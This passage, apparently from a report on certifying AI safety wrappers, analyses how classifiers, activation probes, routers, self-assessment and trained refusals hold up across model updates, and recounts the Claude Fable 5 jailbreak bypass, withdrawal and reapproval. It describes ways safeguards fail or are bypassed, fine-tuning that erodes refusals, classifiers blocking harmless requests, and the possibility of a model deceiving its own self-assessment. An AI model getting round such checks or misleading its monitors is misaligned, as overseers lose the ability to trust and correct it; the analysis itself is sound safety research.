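|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Balanced | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | Strict | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | Balanced | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | Strict | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same for both | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT's perfect certificate is of little use, since at that threshold it blocks 59 of 100 harmless prompts. GPT-2 also has a better certificate than Llama-3.1-8B, which is odd because Llama was clearly the better classifier in the test. The certificate describes the fitted cloud, and the cloud for Llama had to be cruder because the model's space has so many dimensions.

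The deterministic result is less informative than it sounds. A single box around all 10,000 points fails if any of those prompts scores below the threshold, and some did. Llama's lowest score was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. Running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts was enough to find this. Llama's clean result on the 100 test prompts was no guarantee either, because the researchers had used those prompts to set the threshold. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, that result would have been consistent, by the rule of three, with a miss rate of up to 3%, or 300 misses in 10,000.

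Even if the boxes had passed, the certificates would have covered only the last step of the classifier, not the much larger part that turns text into numbers. They would also have covered only harm that resembles the 10,000 prompts. For Llama, a single box contained just 23% of the harmful prompts that the researchers had held back to test it. Kezins and colleagues included no governed model in their experiments, so the certificates would not show how often such a model produces harmful text or what that text looks like.

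### Limits on any filter

Some policies have no perfect filter, and better methods of proof will not change that. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition, but a ban on code that would do harm when run generally doesn't, because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do.

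For such a policy, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts. But these may be texts that hardly anyone would write, and the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a requirement state a tolerated error rate for a specified use and attacker. This seems right, and a tester could check only this kind of requirement.

Ball and colleagues study what a filter with limited computing power can do. Their result for input filters, given in the previous section, also assumes that the filter cannot access the model's internals when in use. A similar result for output filters holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model, provided the harm is hard to recognise from the text, as with a business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

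Deployed systems fit these assumptions only in part. The cryptographic assumptions are standard, and input classifiers usually take much less compute to run than the models they protect. Activation probes, however, read the model's internals, so the result for input filters doesn't apply to them. More importantly, Ball and colleagues prove only that some models defeat input filters. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived, but note that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked contrived until someone exploited them.

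The theorem therefore rules out certifying that a fast input filter with no access to the model's internals will work for every possible model, but it doesn't rule out certifying a filter for one particular model.

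## How much does each kind of wrapper depend on its model?

A certificate for a filter on one particular model lapses when the developer replaces that model, unless the filter depends very little on it. A text classifier depends on the model least because it uses only text, while a trained refusal is part of the model itself. Routers, activation probes and self-assessment, in which a model judges its own conversations, fall in between.

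### Text classifiers

A text classifier reads the request, the reply or both, as the user would see them. Developers usually start from a language model and either train it further on labelled examples or give it written instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes production classifiers of both kinds, all of them versions of Claude. Several can run alongside one conversation, each to detect a particular kind of harm.

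Updating the governed model doesn't change such a text classifier. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that this makes text classifiers easier to reuse across models than anything that reads a model's internal states. However, the test set may no longer match the new model's outputs. The total variation bound is usually too loose to show whether the earlier test results still apply, so a tester has to run the classifier on harmful outputs from the new model and check that the classifier's rules still cover the harms that matter. The classifier needs retraining only if the results are poor.

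A text classifier can also become less accurate even when no model changes, because people change how they write. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers for toxic comments, whose writers adopt coded language to get past moderation. When they moved a classifier from one dataset to another, it caught 71.1% of the toxic comments. After they updated it with examples it was likely to get wrong, it caught 85.2%. On later comments from the same source as the training data, the gain was smaller, from 84.5% to 87.8%. A certificate for a text classifier therefore needs an expiry date, even if the governed model never changes.

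### Routers

The simplest router applies a rule to a classifier's verdict to decide which model answers, if any, and reads no text itself. The rule may be only a few lines of code, so a tester can check every case, and it will work the same way after any update.

Whether the rule is safe, however, depends on the fallback model as well as on the classifier and the governed model. Suppose a certifier approves a router because the fallback model is too weak to help with a cyberattack. The company later installs a stronger fallback model, as Anthropic did when it replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. The router sends the new model the same flagged requests, and some of them may now get useful answers. A new fallback model therefore needs its own test. Ordinary traffic is unsuitable for this test because it contains a smaller share of harmful requests than the traffic a router sends to the fallback model.

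Other routers work from scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind tested for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It chooses between two classifiers instead of two answering models. An activation probe scores every request. The system passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. With 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

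This kind of router depends on the governed model as much as its probe does, because both thresholds are points on the probe's scale and the probe reads the model's internal states. If an update to the model lowers the scores, some harmful requests will fall below the lower threshold and pass without a second check. If an update raises them, more harmless requests will go to Flash, which costs money, and some will land above the upper threshold, where nothing corrects the mistake.

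### Activation probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists are called hidden states, or activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a score from such a list by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. The last step of Kezins and colleagues' classifiers does the same. To find the weights, a developer runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records the activations, and fits the weights so that the harmful prompts score higher.

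Probes add little computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes into its Gemini products. Probes are also fast. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live systems, points out that the signal is available while the model is still reading the prompt, so a probe can stop a reply before any harmful text appears.

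But probes can fail even when the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and found that they did badly on long ones. A common design averages over all the tokens, so a few harmful lines in a long document hardly affect the score. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead helped a good deal. An update that lets users paste in much longer documents could therefore weaken a probe without changing how the model represents harm.

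The more basic difficulty is that a probe's weights make sense only in one model's internal coordinates. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the states of two models lie in spaces with different dimensions and bases, so engineers can't use a direction from one directly in the other. If the new model's states are longer lists of numbers, the old probe won't run, and the engineers will notice. Further training usually leaves the length unchanged, so the old probe still runs and returns plausible scores that may be wrong.

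### An experiment with artificial drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues reported in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026) that a tiny shift in a model's internal states could make a safety classifier useless. They drew 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million reader comments from news sites that paid raters had scored for toxicity. They used 7,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 2,000 for testing.

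They used two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen-0.6B was trained only to predict text, while Qwen-4B-Instruct was also trained to follow instructions. For each comment, they recorded the hidden state of the last token, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers, and rescaled it to length 1 to get what they call an embedding. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear probe whose score is converted into a probability, on the embeddings.

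At no point did they update either model. Instead, they disturbed the embeddings of the test comments, rescaled them to length 1 again, and ran the unchanged classifier on the result. They disturbed them in three ways:

- Gaussian drift adds separate random noise to every number in every embedding.
- Directional drift adds the same vector to all the embeddings.
- Subspace drift turns all the embeddings by a set angle towards a random orientation.

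The size of the disturbance, σ, rose in steps from 0 to 0.10 or 0.15.

The classifiers started with a ROC-AUC (the same measure as Fomin's AUC) of 85% to 90%. Drift below 0.01 lowered their scores by less than 5%, but drift of about 0.02 lowered them to around 50%, the score for random guessing.

The classifiers' average confidence also fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of their errors had a confidence above 80%. (The paper's figures for accuracy and for confident errors among all comments imply a share nearer 80%.) Confidence can stay high because it depends only on a score's distance from the decision boundary, and the noise can push a score across the boundary and leave it just as far away. An operator who watched the average confidence could easily overlook the failure.

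Sahoo and colleagues conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers at every model update. That may be good advice, but the experiment is weak support for it, because a drift of 0.02 is much larger than it sounds. They describe it as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree. This is correct for directional drift. In the Gaussian version, however, each of the 896 numbers receives its own noise with a typical size of 0.02, so the noise as a whole has a length of about

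0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

compared with 1 for the embedding. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. It would be surprising if a simple classifier coped with that. Sahoo and colleagues even add up the noise over all 896 dimensions themselves when they explain the collapse in an appendix.

The result for directional drift is puzzling too. Adding one vector to every embedding changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, so toxic comments should still score higher than harmless ones about as often as before, and ROC-AUC should hardly change. Yet the paper reports that ROC-AUC fell to roughly 46% to 52% for all three kinds of drift at their largest size. Perhaps the code differed from the published formula.

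A real update is also unlikely to resemble independent noise, because changing the model's weights tends to move similar texts in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that their drift may not reflect real updates, and they list the size of real drift among their "critical unknowns". But in the main text they write that the experiment probably underestimates the danger.

The paper also claims that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic text harder to detect from its embeddings. On a standard measure of how well two groups separate, the instruction-trained model scored 0.198 and the other model 0.245. But one model is almost seven times the size of the other, so the training may not be the cause.

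### What real updates do to probes

Researchers who tested probes on updated models found much milder damage on average. Duan trained probes on two models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models and ran the old probes on the updated models.

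Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did almost no harm to the probes. AUC fell by 5 percentage points or more in only 1.9% of cases, and it never fell below 70%, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights, did far more harm. AUC fell by at least 5 points in 43% of cases, or 54% if the model had also been quantised, and about one probe in seven became unusable. The median fall was still only 4 to 6 points, far short of a drop to 50%, which is chance level.

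Some kinds of probe degraded much more often than others. Across all the updates, AUC fell by 5 points or more in 57% of cases for the personal-information probes and in 8% for the refusal probes. A single certificate for a whole set of probes would hide this difference.

Shire and Kim looked at what happens at the threshold a wrapper uses to make its decisions. AUC can miss changes there because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe flags prompts that score 5.5 or more, and an update adds 1 to every score. The order and AUC stay the same, but the probe now flags harmless prompts that used to score 5. In the case mentioned earlier, where false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, AUC fell by only 0.6 percentage points. None of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons showed a larger change in AUC.

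That update is not typical, because few companies would replace a model that only predicts text with one that follows instructions underneath a working wrapper. Their tests of replacing a chat model with its next version are closer to practice. In each test, they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old version and kept it unchanged for the new one.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
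|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 97.8% → 97.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 98.1% → 98.1% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 97.9% → 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 97.8% → 97.7% |

The probes for Qwen and Phi still worked fairly well after those models were updated. The Mistral update is more worrying because the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts afterwards. It also raised far fewer false alarms, which are what users complain about, so the operator might well have mistaken the update for an improvement.

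None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases counts as a serious loss of AUC by Duan's criteria, which is hard to reconcile with Duan's own results for fine-tuning. This may be because Shire and Kim chose the layer at which each probe worked best and averaged over many tokens, whereas Duan read only the last token, at six fixed layers. Neither study tested whether careful probe design accounts for the difference.

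Safety training may disturb a probe more than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to be safe. At the worst-affected layer, the probe's false positive rate rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers, raised it to only 1.6 times the target. A developer who improves a model's refusals could therefore cause more false positives in the probe meant to back them up.

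### Repairing a probe or moving it

An update seldom destroys the information that a probe needs. In Duan's tests, the old probes' directions were slightly wrong for the updated models, and new probes trained on those models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

Duan therefore tried a repair that needs no labelled examples. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applies that map to the new model's hidden states before they go to the unchanged probe. All 111 cases that needed repair met Duan's standard for success, but that standard is low for a safety wrapper: recovering at least half of the lost AUC or bringing AUC above 70%. When Shire and Kim tried the same approach with ridge regression, a common way to fit a linear map, it preserved AUC but left the false positive rate too high or too low by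 a factor of at least 1.5 in every case.

A simpler repair worked better. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, runs them through the updated model, and picks a new threshold that again flags 1% of them. In all nine cases tested, this brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target.

Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, though. In the case where false positives had risen to 15%, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The tester needs labelled harmful prompts to discover this, but they can be old ones. After a routine update, the tester therefore only has to score the stored prompts again, reset the threshold and measure detection. An operator who only wants to know whether something has gone wrong can just check the average and spread of the stored harmless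 prompts' scores. That check caught 92% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUC caught 2%.

If detection is still too low, the developer has to retrain the probe, and the earlier test results then apply to a classifier that is no longer in use. The new probe can differ noticeably from the old one even with the same design and data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes varied so much with their random starting values that it was worth training many and keeping the best.

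Researchers have also moved probes between models of different sizes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* connected two models with a map fitted on neutral text, much like Duan's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a map to move probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The transferred probes almost matched probes built for the larger model, on average across eight classification tasks, if the researchers retrained them.

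The 2025 paper *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* found something similar for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Vectors from two smaller Llama 3 models mostly had a similar effect in the 8-billion-parameter version. These results are encouraging, but they concern models from the same family. A developer who moves a probe this way needs fewer labels and less training time, but still has to test the transferred probe as if it were new.

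### Self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method Anthropic uses to have Claude judge its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see any of this.

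A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation. Claude has just processed it and still has the intermediate results in memory, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few words. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, this adds less than 2% to the cost of running the model.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any harm that both systems miss. The priority scores matter because a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

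凤凰网 reports that Claude learned the task by first training on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for, among other things, choosing the right category of harm and giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's. Claude can therefore pick up Mythos Preview's blind spots. However, it generalised to some kinds of misuse it had not trained on. When Anthropic removed all examples of financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught at least 80% of the fraud in the test.

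Self-assessment improves as the model does. In a test with four model sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. This is an advantage over text classifiers, which gain nothing from an update to the governed model, and over probes, which may get worse after one.

It is also why nobody can certify self-assessment apart from the model. The same weights produce the reply and the assessment, so no part of the wrapper stays fixed when the developer changes them. One update changes both factors in b × m, how often the model produces harmful output and how often it overlooks that output. The developer has to train the new model to assess itself and measure the result from scratch. The trend across sizes makes an improvement likely, but a certifier could hardly assume it, because the newer GPT-5.4 caught fewer jailbreaks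 than GPT-5.2 when researchers used them as classifiers.

Self-assessment also lacks the independence of a separate check. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a "circular dependency": a prompt that led the model to give a harmful reply may still influence it when it judges that reply. The published figures don't show how serious this is. The 78% apparently includes conversations in which Claude refused, where it had already recognised the harm. The miss rate m covers only conversations in which the model produced harmful output, and self-assessment may well do worse on those. A model that had learned to deceive people in its replies could also do so in its assessments.

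Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background and does not rely on it to block replies. 凤凰网 reports that, as a live filter, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording triggered a block and try another. They get no such feedback when it runs in the background. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night, and its staff review the accounts that collect many serious ones. In one case, they traced more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse to a single customer. Zhang and colleagues add that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It is therefore a useful extra layer, even though it is not separate from the model and so cannot be certified on its own.

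### Trained refusals

A developer builds refusals into a model by training it on harmful requests paired with suitable replies, and often then on human feedback. Any later training changes the same weights and can weaken the refusals, even if the new examples are harmless.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it give harmful answers. The researchers started with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 0% on their measure of harmful answers. They sorted the Alpaca dataset into 20 groups of similar examples and picked 100 at random from a group that mostly asked for lists. Fine-tuning on these 100 harmless examples raised the model's score to 56%. Using a similar set from Dolly, another general dataset, resulted in a score of 69%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples was not much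 worse, at 75%.

They attribute this to the model fitting too closely to a narrow set of examples and losing what it had learned before. To test whether the original safety training makes a difference, they built their own safety-trained models from the plain Llama 2, choosing safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data for the later fine-tuning. The models trained on similar examples scored up to 10 percentage points worse after the fine-tuning.

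How well refusals last therefore depends on both the safety data and the new data. A certifier would need to see the two datasets to predict an update's effect. But the researchers recommend that developers keep their safety data confidential, because an attacker could use it to choose the most damaging examples for fine-tuning.

These results don't mean that a developer's own update will remove a model's refusals. Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, and the researchers were looking for examples that would do damage. A developer normally repeats safety training for a new model and tests the model before release. The share of safe responses on OpenAI's severe biology tests, for example, fell by only 1.5 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

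The greater danger is that a customer fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose after the developer has tested it, and nobody repeats the refusal tests. The model may then produce harmful output far more often without anyone noticing.

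## What did the Claude Fable 5 case show about approving safeguards?

Most of the evidence so far concerns wrappers that stay the same while the model changes. In June 2026, Anthropic instead replaced a classifier around Claude Fable 5 without reporting any change to the model, and the US government had to decide whether to let the company offer the model again. This is probably the closest any government has come to approving a safety wrapper.

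### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to cyber defenders in the Project Glasswing programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release a model this capable to the public. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on the new wrapper.

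SC Media reports that the wrapper's classifiers learned from examples of harmful cybersecurity exchanges and from automatically generated attacks. The wrapper did well in tests before the launch. One outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. According to Anthropic, bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The bug bounty result did not rule out a narrow bypass, which gives access to only one kind of behaviour.

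Amazon researchers found a bypass within days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company. A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had received no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a national security threat.

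That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order also covered Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had released it without the cybersecurity safeguards that the bypass was meant to defeat. The government was evidently worried about what the underlying model could do, not only about a fault in Fable 5's wrapper. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

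### Four views of the bypass

The government said little about the technical details. White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that a fix or a pause would have prevented the controls.

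An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about potential security risks, and that it doesn't share the details. Nolan could not establish whether the government had asked for the tests. Amazon probably did not set out to damage Anthropic, since it is a major investor in the company and later helped it review the evidence.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all three found the same software flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* warned that recalling models over such findings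 would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the report showed ordinary defensive work. She thought that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model less useful to defenders. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* (2026) describes an open letter in which dozens of other specialists took her side, though by her account they had not read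 the report.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* counters that Fable 5 may be dangerous if people can easily get past its safeguards, because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without them. This is a good reason to take any bypass seriously. But the argument holds only if the bypass reaches the abilities that made the model dangerous, and Anthropic's comparison suggests that this one did not.

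Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure of the wrapper. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they are less likely to miss a harmful one. It calls these extra blocks a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers bypassed the classifiers only for requests within this margin.

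The bypass raises the miss rate if testers count everything the classifier is set to block, but it may not if they count only harmful output. A certifier would have to choose one of these measures before testing, but in June Anthropic and the government had not agreed on a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts.

### The new classifier and CAISI's tests

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

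This is a miss rate of less than 1%, but only for one technique the developers already knew about. It doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a new technique. Anthropic also didn't say how many cases it tested. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent trials without a miss.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and the router sends these to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged this increase but didn't say how large it is, so nobody outside the company can weigh it against the 99% figure.

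Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Her earlier claim that the behaviour could not be fixed looks too strong if the classifier really blocks it 99% of the time, although she meant that it could not be fixed without this loss of usefulness. If she and Anthropic are right that the behaviour was harmless, blocking it may have done little to reduce the harmful output that gets through.

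The independent check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". In an earlier collaboration with CAISI, Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores so they could refine their attacks.

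But this is Anthropic's summary of the verdict, and it leaves out which attacks CAISI tried, how often they worked and what result would have counted as a failure. CAISI may not have been free to publish the details. The Center for AI Safety reports that in early June administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

The verdict is also an odd reason for lifting the controls, because it applies to both the old and the new safeguards. The government had forced the model off the market when it had the old safeguards, then allowed it back with the new ones. Either the new classifier made a difference that "extraordinarily strong" doesn't capture, or the decision also depended on other things.

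### What the government approved

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted US organisations, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was judging the model's users as well as its safeguards, since a short list of approved users limits misuse in a way that no classifier does.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In ISO/IEC's terms, the object of the approval was the model together with its wrapper. The approval was not a certification, because the government had published no requirements that Fable 5 had to meet. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, told CyberScoop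 that Congress should pass a law on how the government tests and approves such models.

The approval also had conditions. According to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Putting a stronger model under the same wrapper would presumably be such a change.

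This was about the easiest case an approver could face. Anthropic reported no change to the model between 12 and 30 June, so b, the rate at which the unguarded model produces harmful output, should have stayed the same for any given set of requests. The testers only had to find out how the new classifier changed the miss rate m and false positives. Even so, CAISI tested the new safeguards as well, instead of relying on what it knew about the old ones. Nobody tested whether the classifier would work as well with Fable 5's successor, and the approval doesn't cover that.

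For later models and safeguards, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- Before the broad release of a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. They can then evaluate the model and test the safeguards themselves, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- When someone identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify the government. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently.
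- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first two commitments would give an outside tester regular access to new wrappers, which is more than most certifiers of AI could now expect. However, they don't require Anthropic to wait for a satisfactory result. A minor model update that doesn't advance the frontier would not trigger the first commitment, even if it made an existing probe or classifier less accurate.

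### A specification that depends on other models

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity uses into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. "Dual use" means both attackers and defenders benefit. The classifiers should block everything in the first two categories and allow benign use. They should also allow many low-risk dual-use requests, but they block a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.

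A tester can check most entries without looking at any other AI model. The exception is finding unknown flaws in software, which is high-risk or low-risk depending on whether other widely available models can easily find the same flaws. A tester has to run other companies' models on the same code to label a test example correctly. Anthropic did much the same when it checked whether Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

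Suppose a certifier tests the classifier in July on 100 flaws that only Fable 5 can find, and the classifier correctly blocks the requests for all of them. In September, a rival releases a model that can find 60 of the 100. Those 60 requests now belong in the low-risk category, and blocking them is at best part of the safety margin. The certifier's score for that part of the specification is now out of date.

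An outdated classifier of this kind is too cautious, so the certificate would overstate its usefulness, not its safety. If Anthropic and companies with similar rules keep their classifiers up to date, they may all relax them after one developer releases a strong model with weak safeguards, because that release makes more flaws "widely available". Anthropic reasons that blocking an ability attackers can get elsewhere mainly hurts defenders. This is sensible for each company, but the total risk could rise while every wrapper still meets its specification.

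### How a jailbreak's rating changes

Anthropic published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks at the same time, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
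- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the answer to the first question is "no further at all", they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

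Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on many servers. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool could, which would have been serious. In a third example, someone does this today. The model does the same thing as before, but the rating drops to CJS-0 because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

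A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. It also can't be carried over to a new model. A jailbreak might get past Fable 5's classifier but yield only flaws that any model could find, so assessors rate it CJS-0 and Anthropic leaves it alone. The same jailbreak could be serious from the day of release if it works on a successor that finds flaws no other model can. A certifier could not conclude from a history of harmless jailbreaks that the wrapper is good enough for the next model.

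The severity framework and the specification can also conflict. Anthropic's specification lists exploit development as something the classifiers should block, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. By that standard, the exploit code in Amazon's report looks like a miss. Under the framework, it would probably rate CJS-0, because every model Anthropic tested could write it. The government could have cited the specification and Anthropic the framework, and both would have been right. A certifier would need to specify which of the two it uses.

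### The August biology update

Fable 5's biology classifier had caused far more false positives than the cybersecurity classifier was designed to cause. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that blocks less. Users can now ask about lab results, symptoms and many clinical matters, but the classifier should still flag virology, toxicology and molecular design.

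Biology-related fallbacks fell by 85%, so Fable 5 now answers about 850 of every 1,000 such requests that the old classifier would have sent to the fallback model. Most of these are presumably harmless, but the fall would be 85% whether none or ten of them were dangerous, so it is not evidence about the miss rate. Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure.

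Changing the fallback model from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 can matter more than a small change in the classifier. Suppose users send 1,000 dangerous requests, the classifier flags 99% of them, and Fable 5 gives a harmful answer to 80% of the rest. The invented figures below show the effect of changing only the fallback model.

| Share of flagged requests that the fallback model answers harmfully | Harmful answers from Fable 5 | Harmful answers from the fallback model | Total |
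|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | about 10 | about 18 |
| 5% | 8 | about 50 | about 58 |

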